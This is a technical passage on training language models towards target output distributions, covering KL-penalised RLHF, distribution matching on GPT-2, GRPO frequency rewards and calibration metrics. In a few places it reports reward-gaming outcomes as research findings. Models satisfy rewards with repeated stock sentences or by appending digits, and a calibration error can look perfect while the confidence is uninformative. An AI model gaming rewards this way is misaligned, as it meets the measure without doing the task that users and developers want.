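a covariance over the reference model's own responses. They tested this as a forecast of how much the training reward itself would rise, and the estimate typically settled with fewer than a thousand responses per prompt. It needed more when $\beta$ was small, because a few high-reward responses then dominate the average. Rare side effects would probably need many more samples too, since a thousand responses may not include a single example of a one-in-10,000 behaviour.

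### One rate over many prompts

A chatbot's refusal rate is an average over many prompts, and the reference model has a different distribution of responses for each. The natural extension is to minimise the *average* divergence over prompts, subject to a single constraint on the average rate. A single constraint has a single multiplier, so the solution has the same form on every prompt, with one $\lambda$ for all of them:

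$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{a(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor on every prompt. For example, if a developer thinks a model refuses too much, reaching the target rate might require dividing the odds by 9 on each of three equally common prompts.

| Prompt | Refusal rate before | Odds before | Odds after | Refusal rate after | Divergence (nats) |
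|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a weapon | 99% | 99 | 11 | 91.7% | 0.106 |
| Borderline medical question | 50% | 1 | 0.111 | 10% | 0.368 |
| Ordinary question | 1% | 0.0101 | 0.00112 | 0.1% | 0.006 |
| Average | 50% | | | 33.9% | 0.160 |

The refusal rate changes most on the borderline prompt, by 40 percentage points, which is probably what the developer wanted. But the model now complies with the request for a weapon about 8% of the time instead of 1%. The developer could reach the same average by changing the model's behavior only on the borderline prompt, which it would then refuse about 2% of the time. The average KL divergence would then be 0.20 nats instead of 0.16. The smallest-change rule therefore gives up some of the refusals that matter most, because KL divergence doesn't measure how bad the new responses are.

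The invented example with ten prompts, where the refusal rate had to rise from 20% to 30%, shows the same thing in the other direction. The smallest-change solution multiplies each prompt's odds of refusal by about 3.8. The model then refuses the harmless question about "killing" a process 72% of the time, compared with 91% when following the gradient of the rate loss, and refuses each ordinary question 7% of the time, compared with 3%. The average divergence is smaller (0.07 nats against 0.10), but a user with ordinary questions would notice more refusals.

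A better choice of feature can prevent this. If $\phi$ counts only refusals of *harmless* requests, the factor never applies to the request for a weapon, and the ideal solution leaves the model's responses to that request unchanged. Someone then has to decide which requests are harmless, which brings back some of the labelling that a target rate was meant to avoid. However, the developer only needs to label the prompts, not every response.

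### Fixing a rate or fixing a price

Ordinary RLHF leads to the same family of solutions. For any policy $\pi$, its objective of expected reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ equals

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. If the reward is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 otherwise, $\pi^*$ is the moment-constraint solution with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same result for agents, with whole sequences of states in place of single responses.

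Under a moment constraint, the developer sets the rate and $\lambda$ follows from it, whereas under a KL penalty the developer sets $\beta$, the penalty per nat of divergence, and the rate follows from that. At $\beta = 0.455$ the odds grow ninefold, so a feature that starts at 1% rises to about 8%, one at 10% rises to 50%, and one at 50% rises to 90%. The same $\beta$ produces a different rate if the developer switches to a new reference model or users start asking different questions. The three-prompt calculation also applies to RLHF, because a reward for complying multiplies the odds by the same factor on every prompt.

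Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues argue that reward maximisation can't express a distributional constraint, since it computes a reward for one response at a time, and that $\beta$ has no clear meaning. The first point holds only without a KL penalty. When there is a penalty, some value of $\beta$ (and a negative reward, if the rate has to fall) gives exactly the distribution that meets the constraint with the smallest change to the model, but that value has to be found by trial and error. Rewards that depend on the gap between the current rate and the target, as in the GRPO-based method of Kulkarni and colleagues, avoid this search by adjusting the incentive during training.

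The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a penalty the best policy produces only the highest-scoring response. Even a perfect reward wouldn't fix this, because a language model shouldn't give only one response, however good it is. They interpret the penalized solution $\pi^*$ as the posterior in Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

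This view is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it. If a trained model behaves badly, the developer can ask whether the target was wrong or training failed to match it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede, however, that the Bayesian view gives little help with choosing $\beta$.

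### Training a network towards the target

A language model generates one token at a time, but $\phi$ may depend on the complete response, so knowing the formula for $p$ is not enough to produce text from it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore work in two stages.

The first stage finds $\lambda$. They sample a large number of responses $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from the reference model and compute the features of each. For any candidate $\lambda$, the average that the feature would have under $p$ is approximately

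$$\hat\mu(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\lambda\phi(x_j)}\,\phi(x_j)}{\sum_j e^{\lambda\phi(x_j)}}.$$

Gradient descent then adjusts $\lambda$ until $\hat\mu(\lambda)$ is close to the target. This step is needed when several features overlap, as when a biography is about both art and business. For a single yes/no feature, $\lambda$ can be computed directly from the odds.

The second stage trains a network $\pi_\theta$ to imitate $p$. Write $P(x) = a(x)e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$ for the target before dividing by $Z$, and $q$ for the model that supplies the samples, which at first is the reference model. Training then repeats four steps:

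1. Sample responses from $q$.
2. Give each response the weight $P(x)/q(x)$.
3. Change $\theta$ to make each response more probable, in proportion to its weight.
4. Estimate whether $\pi_\theta$ is now closer to $p$ than $q$ is, and if so, replace $q$ with $\pi_\theta$.

The weights correct for sampling from $q$ instead of $p$, so on average these updates reduce $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. In the 10% to 50% example, the first updates are supervised fine-tuning on the model's own samples, with a weight of 9 for responses that have the feature and 1 for the rest. As $q$ approaches $p$, all the weights approach $Z$, which is 1.8 here.

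The aggregate objective sets $\lambda$, and then every response gets its own score. Unlike the bare rate loss, these scores also keep the rest of the distribution in place. If the network shifts probability from one biography of a woman to another for no reason, samples of the first get a larger weight, which raises its probability again.

The updates are noisy because, even near the solution, every sampled response pushes its own probability up, and the pushes cancel only on average. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting $Z\pi_\theta(x)/q(x)$ from each weight, so that the weights average zero and all become zero once $\pi_\theta$ equals $p$. When they trained GPT-2 to use the word "amazing" with batches of 256 samples, the corrected method reached a rate of 50% after a million samples, while the uncorrected method never reached 50%.

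### Results on GPT-2

The experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used models that are tiny by today's standards. Khalifa and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, 7.4% of which were about women. They set a target of 50%, and training raised the share to 36.7%. In a second run they set targets for four professions at once.

| Subject of the biography | Before | Target | After |
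|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

Rates that had to fall ended within two percentage points of the target, but those that had to rise a long way stopped well short, especially for science, the rarest subject. When the team set targets of 100% for scientists and 50% for women, 74.7% of the biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

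Some of the shortfall may come from the first stage. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting $\lambda$ once the squared error in the averages fell below 0.01, which allows an error of up to ten percentage points for a single feature. So the network could have been trained to imitate a distribution with about 40% women.

They also compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in 17 experiments with pointwise constraints. In one, a classifier had to rate the text as very positive. Plain reward maximisation produced strings like "high quality performance high quality performance product". Adding a KL penalty produced mostly fluent English, but 4,418 of the 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, and 3,560 were a second stock sentence. The samples shown from the distribution-matching method were varied, though some of its outputs across the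 experiments didn't meet their constraints.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues measured this trade-off. The table shows their results for the list of science words, with the ideal solution added for comparison. The last column measures how much different samples share phrases, so a lower score means more variety.

| Model | Texts with a science word | Divergence from GPT-2 (nats) | Overlap between samples |
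|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Reward only | 100% | 66.7 | 0.97 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 100% | 5.9 | 0.90 |
| Distribution matching | 54% | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Ideal solution | 100% | 2.8 | |

The other five pointwise tasks followed a similar pattern. Reward maximisation met the constraint every time, with a divergence of 65 to 117 nats, while distribution matching met it 49% to 77% of the time, with a divergence of 1.4 to 7.5 nats. The team automatically tuned the KL penalty to hold divergence near 6 nats, so the 5.9 in its row doesn't show how little divergence that method needed. That method also met the constraint far more often here. The results clearly show that optimising a reward with no penalty ruins the model, but they are much weaker evidence that distribution matching beats a well-tuned penalty.

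In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) extended the method to models that respond to prompts by giving every prompt its own target distribution. They trained a small translation model to write numbers as digits, so that "two" became "2" rather than the French "deux". The share of translations that did so rose from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality. Plain reward maximisation also met the requirement, but it did so by adding all the digits to the end of each translation. In another experiment, the share of generated Python functions that compiled rose from about 40% to 65%. Reward maximisation also raised this share, partly by making the functions shorter, which left fewer places for errors. These constraints were all pointwise, and the team left target rates for prompted models to later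 work.

### Why a trained network only approximates the solution

The side-effect formula describes the distribution $p$, which a trained network never matches exactly. In the table of science words, raising the rate from 6% to 54% should require a divergence of about 0.9 nats from GPT-2, but the trained network's divergence was 2.1 nats. More than half of that divergence did nothing to raise the rate. It came from changes within the two classes that the ideal solution doesn't make, and the formula can't predict their effects.

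One cause is that all examples share the model's parameters, so an update that makes one biography of a woman more likely also affects texts with similar wording, including some about men. Sampling adds to the problem when a feature is rare. If the reference model shows it once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 512 contains an example only about one time in twenty, and the network has to generalize to the whole class from those few examples.

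The type of divergence also influences which errors remain. The distribution-matching method minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is large if the network gives very low probability to responses that $p$ produces. RLHF in effect minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p)$, which is large if the network produces responses that $p$ doesn't. Both are zero when $\pi_\theta = p$. When the match is imperfect, the first can leave some unwanted responses, while the second can leave some of the variety in $p$ missing. This fits the GPT-2 results, although unstable training may also have contributed to them.

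*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) showed how to draw samples whose distribution is as close to the target $p$ as one likes. The method samples from an approximate model $q$ and accepts or rejects each response according to the ratio $P(x)/q(x)$, much like keeping one in nine of the responses without the feature. A stricter threshold brings the accepted responses closer to $p$ but rejects more of them. The method therefore takes a lot of computation for a chatbot, but it is practical for producing a data set or checking what the ideal solution looks like.

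More recent training methods also fall short of the theoretical limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, on a one-billion-parameter summarisation model and a seven-billion-parameter model trained for safety. At every level of divergence they tested, both algorithms gained substantially less reward than the limit allows. Sampling many responses and keeping the best one came close to the limit. A forecast from the side-effect formula is therefore best read as describing a perfect optimiser, and a real training run will usually drift further for the same gain.

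Imperfect feature detectors cause errors even when the optimiser is perfect. Suppose a detector recognises 80% of biographies of women and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10% of biographies are really about women, it flags 12.5% of all biographies. If training then raises the flagged share to exactly 50%, the side-effect formula, with $g$ as the true subject, shows that the real share of women reaches only 33%. Wrongly flagged biographies grow from 4.5% of the output to 18%, while the developer still measures 50% with the detector.

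## Training a model to match a target distribution

The methods tested on GPT-2 first work out an ideal distribution over whole responses and then train a network to imitate it. More recent work puts the target frequencies into the reward that GRPO uses. The model writes a group of responses, a program counts how often each kind of output appears, and training raises the probability of the kinds that appear too rarely.

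### Why a reward for correctness lets a mixture drift

A correct solution to a mathematics problem earns the same reward in French as in Chinese, so rewarding correctness doesn't preserve a model's mix of languages. If the model is slightly more accurate in one language, that language becomes a little more likely with every update. Even when accuracy is equal, random variation in sampling shifts the mix, and the reward doesn't correct the shift.

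Kulkarni and colleagues saw this in programming as well as in the multilingual mathematics described earlier. Qwen3-4B-Instruct originally wrote nearly all its programs in Python. They fine-tuned it on correct solutions in Python, C++, Java, Go and JavaScript until it used all five about equally. When they then trained it on correctness alone, it largely went back to Python.

The KL penalty towards the reference model does little to stop this. Kulkarni and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.04. Moving from an even split over five languages to a single language produces a divergence of $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats, so the penalty is about 0.06, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. Choosing a language in which the model is seven percentage points more accurate than its average would outweigh that penalty.

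Researchers noticed the loss of variety well before GRPO. Kulkarni and colleagues cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that post-training can concentrate probability on fewer outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low entropy, meaning that a few outputs have most of the probability, as a characteristic of RLHF models.

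Adding a bonus for entropy spreads probability without regard to the target proportions. For example, a coin that should land heads once in 200 flips needs less randomness than a fair one. When Arabi and colleagues trained a model with an entropy bonus and a reward for valid answers, its samples ended up further from the target distributions than the untrained model's.

### Giving each response its own credit

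Suppose a model flips a simulated coin 64 times and the share of heads is 0.2 away from the target. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing if all 64 flips get the natural reward of −0.2, because GRPO cancels any reward that the whole group shares. Arabi and colleagues tested this for ten steps, and the gradient was zero at every step.

To try to fix this, they sampled 256 responses to one prompt, split them into four groups of 64, and gave each response its group's score minus the average of the four scores. This produces a signal, but a crude one. In a group with too many heads, the heads and tails all get the same credit, so the model can learn which to produce only by comparing a few noisy group scores.

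The group score also penalises sampling noise. For example, a target might give one outcome 90% of the probability and split the other 10% among 64 rare outcomes. If a model samples perfectly from this target, groups of 64 samples have an average total variation distance of 0.106 from it, because no group can reproduce the target exactly. A model that always gives the common outcome has a distance of 0.1, so it scores better.

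With this reward, the median distance on most of the training distributions started and ended at 0.55. The evidence is less one-sided for types of distribution absent from training. On those, the group score removed 25% to 31% of the error, depending on group size, and credit for individual responses removed 34% to 39%. The confidence intervals overlapped.

*Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the group score but divides it among the group's members. It compares several groups sampled under the same conditions, then gives more of a group's credit to the members whose removal would reduce its diversity most. This is useful when the goal can't be measured by counting categories, as with variety among molecules. When the goal is a set of frequencies, a developer can calculate each response's credit directly from the counts.

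### The witness advantage

Let $q(x)$ be the target probability of outcome $x$ and $\pi_\theta(x)$ the probability that the model produces it. Arabi and colleagues minimise the squared distance

$$D(\theta) = \sum_x \big(\pi_\theta(x) - q(x)\big)^2.$$

Its negative gradient is $2\sum_x (q(x)-\pi_\theta(x))\nabla\pi_\theta(x)$. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, this is an average over the model's own samples:

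$$-\nabla D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,2\,(q(x)-\pi_\theta(x))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)\,\big].$$

The right reward for each sample is therefore $2(q(x)-\pi_\theta(x))$, twice the gap between target and actual frequency that Kulkarni and colleagues use. The only unknown is $\pi_\theta(x)$, which Arabi and colleagues estimate from the rest of the rollout group:

$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big).$$

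Here $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the *other* responses that have the same outcome as response $i$. The name "witness advantage" comes from maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two distributions by finding a function whose average differs most between them. Statisticians call that function the witness, and here it is proportional to $\pi_\theta(x) - q(x)$.

Suppose the target is 25% heads and a group of eight coin flips has five heads and three tails. Each head has four other heads among the remaining seven flips, and each tail has two other tails.

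| Outcome | Target | Share among the other seven | Advantage | After subtracting the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (five flips) | 0.25 | 4/7 = 0.57 | −0.64 | −0.59 |
| Tails (three flips) | 0.75 | 2/7 = 0.29 | +0.93 | +0.98 |

Training makes heads less likely and tails more likely, in proportion to the gap. Arabi and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that a larger gap still produces a larger update.

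Leaving each response out of its own count avoids biasing the updates. Suppose the model already produces exactly the target 25% heads. If the count for each response included that response, a group of eight would average $(1 + 7\times0.25)/8 = 34\%$ heads when the response is heads, and 78% tails when it is tails. Both outcomes would seem too common, but heads would exceed its target by more, so the updates would push a perfect model towards tails.

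Subtracting the group mean reintroduces a smaller bias of the same kind, because every response also affects the advantages of the others. Arabi and colleagues derive the distribution at which the average update is zero. For the 25% coin, this is 20.8% heads in groups of eight and 24.6% in groups of 64. If each response were also counted in its own scoring, groups of eight would settle at 16.7%.

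### Choosing a measure of the gap

GAPO, a 2025 method by Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, had already used frequencies within a rollout group as a reward. It assumes that every valid answer should be equally common, and it includes each response when calculating that response's frequency. Kulkarni and colleagues showed that GAPO's frequency reward corresponds to the squared distance from a uniform target. They replaced the uniform target with any target the developer chooses, and derived rewards for three other measures of the gap between the model's distribution and the target.

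Two of these are forward KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, and reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$. The third, Jensen–Shannon divergence, averages the KL divergences of both distributions from their midpoint $m = (q+\pi)/2$. The last three columns of the table give the rewards for three categories in a group of 16 responses.

| Measure | Reward for a response in category $z$ | Target 20%, one response | Target 20%, ten responses | Target 0%, one response |
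|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | $q(z)-\pi(z)$ | +0.14 | −0.43 | −0.06 |
| Forward KL | $q(z)/\pi(z) - 1$ | +2.20 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| Reverse KL | $\log q(z) - \log \pi(z)$ | +1.16 | −1.14 | $-\infty$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\frac12(\log m(z)-\log\pi(z))$ | +0.37 | −0.21 | −0.35 |

GRPO rescales the rewards within a group, so the relative sizes of the rewards in a row matter more than their absolute sizes. The squared distance responds mainly to the overused category and hardly at all to a single response in a forbidden one. Forward KL strongly rewards the rare category. Reverse KL's penalty for the forbidden category has no upper limit, so Kulkarni and colleagues gave forbidden categories a tiny positive target to keep it finite.

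They tested all four measures on the five languages and the five programming languages, with a reward that combined correctness and the gap. One target was an even split. The other excluded two languages (English and Chinese for mathematics, Python and C++ for programming) and divided the rest evenly. In mathematics, training with any of the four measures came close to the even split, but the results differed on the second target. In programming, the median Jensen–Shannon divergence from the second target was 0.006 nats with reverse KL and 0.095 nats with the squared distance. If the three permitted languages were evenly balanced, those figures would mean that about 2% and 25% of programs used the excluded languages.

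In a simpler task, where the model only had to name one of five oceans or pick from a similar list, forward KL rather than reverse KL matched the targets best. However, forward KL produced more invalid answers than the squared distance. Kulkarni and colleagues don't know why the ranking changed. The squared distance did worst in most of the comparisons, despite its simple derivation.

A cruder reward depends only on whether the model's share is above or below the target. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reward to stop outsiders from learning about private training data by sampling a model, for example by counting how many of the patients it describes are women. It trains the model to produce a chosen ratio instead of the one it had learned. If the share of women in a group of responses is too low, responses about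 women get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If the share is too high, the rewards are reversed. Training stops once the share is within a tolerance of the target. With several categories, responses from underrepresented categories get 1, those from overrepresented ones get 0, and categories within the tolerance are left out of the update.

This worked fairly well with very large groups. For a medical dialogue model trained on full conversations, the average distance from an even split fell from 14.3 percentage points to 3.5 with 500 responses per group. For a medical calculation model trained only to answer questions, the distance from a 5% target fell from 20.5 points to 1.6 with 800 responses per group. The models' scores on their medical tasks changed by less than a point. But when Huang and colleagues tried four new prompts on the dialogue model, the distance fell only from 14.1 points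 to 8.6, so the ratio depended partly on the training prompts.

The stopping rule may explain some of the remaining error. With 500 valid responses and a tolerance of three percentage points, a model whose true rate is 55% has about an 18% chance of passing the check for a 50% target at any given step. Repeating the check at every step makes a run more likely to stop early by luck.

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, put many of these objectives into one framework. They consider any convex penalty on the distribution of final answers, together with a KL penalty towards the reference model $\pi_0$. They then introduce an auxiliary distribution $t$ over answers and treat the problem as a game, in which the policy adjusts to $t$ and $t$ adjusts to the policy. For a fixed $t$, the best policy is

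$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; t(\text{answer}(y)).$$

As in the smallest-change solution for a single rate, lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer keep their relative probabilities.

The choice of penalty determines the target distribution $t$. An ordinary reward $r$ gives a fixed $t$ proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, while a penalty on low entropy gives a $t$ that puts more weight on answers the model rarely produces. In each case, the GRPO reward for a response is $\log t$ evaluated at its answer.

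The auxiliary distribution $t$ generally differs from the distribution the developer wants. If the reference model gives 80% heads and the goal is 25%, setting $t$ to 25% heads would leave the policy at 57%, because the formula multiplies the reference distribution by $t$. To reach 25%, $t$ has to be about 8% heads. A developer who used the log of the desired frequencies as the reward, along with the KL penalty, would therefore end up well short of the goal.

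The framework also covers cases where nobody specifies the frequencies. In one experiment, Mohri and colleagues trained three models of about three billion parameters without using any correct answers. The target came from the consensus among each model's own answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. This objective deliberately removes variety, because answers that agree are more likely to be right.

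### How close the models get, and what it costs

Even a perfect sampler misses its target in a finite sample. If someone flips a fair coin 500 times, the total variation distance from 50/50 averages 0.018, and the average is larger when there are more possible outcomes. Arabi and colleagues therefore report excess total variation, which is the measured distance minus the average distance of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. An excess of zero means the model samples as well as a perfect sampler.

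They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 distributions from five families, such as biased coins and Poisson distributions, which took about an hour on one GPU. They compared the witness advantage with supervised cross-entropy, which computes the model's probability for each possible answer and trains the model towards the stated probability. The table gives median excess total variation and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The first two rows leave out Zipf distributions, which have many very rare outcomes.

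| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distributions | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy fitted familiar distributions better than the witness advantage did, but it lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval, while the witness advantage barely changed either. Training on the model's own samples may not fully explain this difference, because the cross-entropy run also had no KL penalty and used five times the learning rate, and Arabi and colleagues didn't tune it to preserve other abilities. They note that an earlier team used a gentler version of the same objective and reported little change on a general benchmark.

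Training reduced error more than any adjustment that left the weights unchanged. Choosing the best sampling temperature for each new distribution, with the right answer known in advance, removed 19% of the error, while training with the witness advantage removed 36%. Larger untrained models did no better than the small one. But the trained model was still far from a perfect sampler. For the coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, its probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, about eight times the target. The main training run produced no improvement on one of the new families, the number of empty boxes after balls are dropped into them at random.

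Results were better on opinion surveys, which offer only a few options. Arabi and colleagues trained the model on GlobalOpinionQA questions that stated how a country's respondents had answered, and on descriptions of urns of coloured balls. On survey questions held out from training, the excess total variation fell from 0.26 to 0.03. On the book preferences collected by Meister and colleagues, which were not used in training, it fell from 0.48 to 0.15. The error also fell, from 0.31 to 0.11, when the prompt left out the percentages and the model had to infer them from the context. This time, training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points, more than chance would explain.

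Training a model to match a target mixture can make it less accurate at its task. Kulkarni and colleagues' distribution-matched models were 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the ones they trained on correctness alone. On the programming problems, correctness-only training reached 37.9%, while matching a distribution gave 31.7% to 35.2%. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 46.5% of the problems it attempted in C++ and 15.1% of those in Go, so a target with more Go will lower the average even if the model gets no worse at programming. Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't separate this effect from a real loss of skill, because each model chose which problems to answer in which language. After reinforcement learning, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher than before.

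### Drawing the labels from the target

Ordinary per-example targets can also teach a model a distribution, if the labels are drawn at random from it. For example, if a program draws a new coin-flip label each time the prompt appears, the updates towards heads and towards tails average out, and the expected supervised loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the one that produced the labels.

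In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) compared this with supplying the full distribution. They call both versions Calibration Fine-Tuning, though "calibration" here means that a model's samples follow the requested distribution, not that its stated confidence is accurate. The prompts asked for one random number from a named distribution. In the "hard-target" version, the model trained on numbers that a program had drawn from that distribution. In the "soft-target" version, it trained on the correct probability for each possible next token. For example, suppose that each digit is one token, "12" should come up 10% of the time and "15" 30%, and no other answer starts with 1. After the token "1", the targets are then 25% for "2" and 75% for "5".

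Baldelli and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, training on 24 families of distributions and holding back 12 others. Both versions cut the sampling error, measured as Wasserstein distance, by a median factor of two to four. The main hard-target runs took about ten times as many training steps, since each label carries less information. When both versions were given the same number of steps, there was no statistically significant difference between them. So a developer who can draw samples from a target doesn't need to write out its probabilities, which helps when there are too many possible outputs to list.

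Soft-target training made answers more varied even for requests that don't mention a distribution. When the original Gemma-3-27B was asked 100 times for things like a random city or animal, only 5.8% of its answers were distinct. After training, this rose to 40.1%. Eight of the 12 models also improved on NoveltyBench, which scores responses for both variety and quality. GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied answers, but its NoveltyBench score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 because their quality dropped.

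Some models got worse at other tasks, most clearly arithmetic, where scores on a small version of GSM8K fell substantially on average. On a combined score over five benchmarks, Qwen3-14B improved from 0.68 to 0.72 with both soft and hard targets, while GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with soft targets and 0.39 with hard ones. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers, with no reasoning before them, may teach models to answer too briefly. If that's right, the cause is the format of the examples rather than the distribution, and mixing in some worked problems might prevent it. They trained only adapters, which are small added sets of weights, and most of the declines were much smaller than in the cross-entropy run by Arabi and colleagues, which suggests that the training recipe caused much of the damage in that run.

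### Rare outcomes and missing categories

A method that learns from counts has trouble with outcomes too rare to appear in most groups of responses. Suppose an outcome should appear once in 1,000 responses and each group has 64. Its frequency among the other 63 responses is either zero, which is below the target, or at least 1.6%, which is far above it. A reward that uses only the direction of the gap therefore depends on whether the outcome appeared, not on the target probability. On average, this reward stays positive until the outcome's probability reaches 1.1%, about eleven times the target, where it has an even chance of appearing among the other 63.

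The witness advantage avoids this because it also uses the size of the gap. When the rare outcome is missing from the other responses, its advantage is only +0.002. When it appears once among them, its advantage is −0.03. The small, frequent rewards balance the large, occasional penalties exactly when the outcome has its target probability. In Arabi and colleagues' tests on Zipf distributions, the median distance from the target ended at 0.10 with the witness advantage and 0.60 with a reward that kept only the sign. On the other training families, where rare outcomes matter less, the two performed about equally well. Huang and colleagues' 0/1 reward is nearly the same as the sign reward, but they didn't run into this problem with targets of 5% and 50% and hundreds of responses per group.

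A category that has almost vanished is harder to restore, because on-policy training can only reward what the model produces. If a category has fallen to 2% of responses, a group of 16 contains no example of it 72% of the time. If all 16 responses belong to one category, the reward for matching the distribution cancels out. Kulkarni and colleagues found runs in which a language in the target distribution had dropped below 2% of responses, with nothing in the reward to bring it back. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026), which trains a model to write optimisation problems, uses a diversity reward with the same weakness. Once all the valid problems in a group share a structure, each gets a score of 0.5 and the diversity reward has no effect.

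Groups in which every sample earns the same reward become more common as training proceeds. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) calculates how often this happens when a model chooses among 16 sets of software tools. With groups of six, it happens at most 0.2% of the time if the model chooses evenly, but 17% to 21% of the time after GRPO training. Larger groups make it less common but require more computation.

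Small groups also distort the size of the rewards. Leaving out each response's own count makes the reward for the squared distance unbiased before centring, but the KL and Jensen–Shannon rewards use ratios and logarithms of the estimated frequency. Because the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of the average, these rewards are biased even when the frequency estimate is right on average. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), a follow-up to Mohri and colleagues' work, looks for estimators without this bias.

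Developers can make sure that every category is present before reinforcement learning starts. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the starting version of their model for its coverage of the five languages. The most accurate version used only its strongest language, so the distribution reward would have had no outputs in the other four to reinforce. The researchers found that a category could still disappear later, even with good initial coverage.

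Another option is to combine the reward with some supervised training. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) does this for patients with several correct diagnoses. Its reward divides the credit for a diagnosis by the number of times it appears in the group, and an added supervised loss raises the probability of correct diagnoses that the group missed. A supervised target can teach an answer that the model never gives by itself, but somebody has to supply that answer, which is one word for a coin flip and a full worked solution for a mathematics problem in Hindi.

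## Training calibrated confidence

To train a model towards a target distribution, someone has to supply the frequencies. In calibration, the target is the model's own accuracy at each level of confidence, which nobody can supply in advance because it shifts as training changes how well the model answers. In most work on this problem, the model writes its confidence as a number beside its answer. Researchers can also compute confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or from how often repeated samples agree.

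### What expected calibration error leaves out

Write $q$ for the stated confidence and $a$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model is from perfect calibration. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by stated confidence (ten bins are common) and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

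$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

A model can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it is right on 60% of questions and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. All its answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence match, so the ECE is zero. But the confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. Mann and McCallum's classifier had the same problem when it gave every item the average distribution of labels.

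Training can produce something close to this. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before reasoning about mathematics problems. The model's ECE was 0.023, among the lowest in the comparison, but its AUROC was 0.508. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but doesn't use it to choose between methods, because a model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE over all answers can also hide opposite errors in different groups of people or topics.

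### How a per-example score trains calibration

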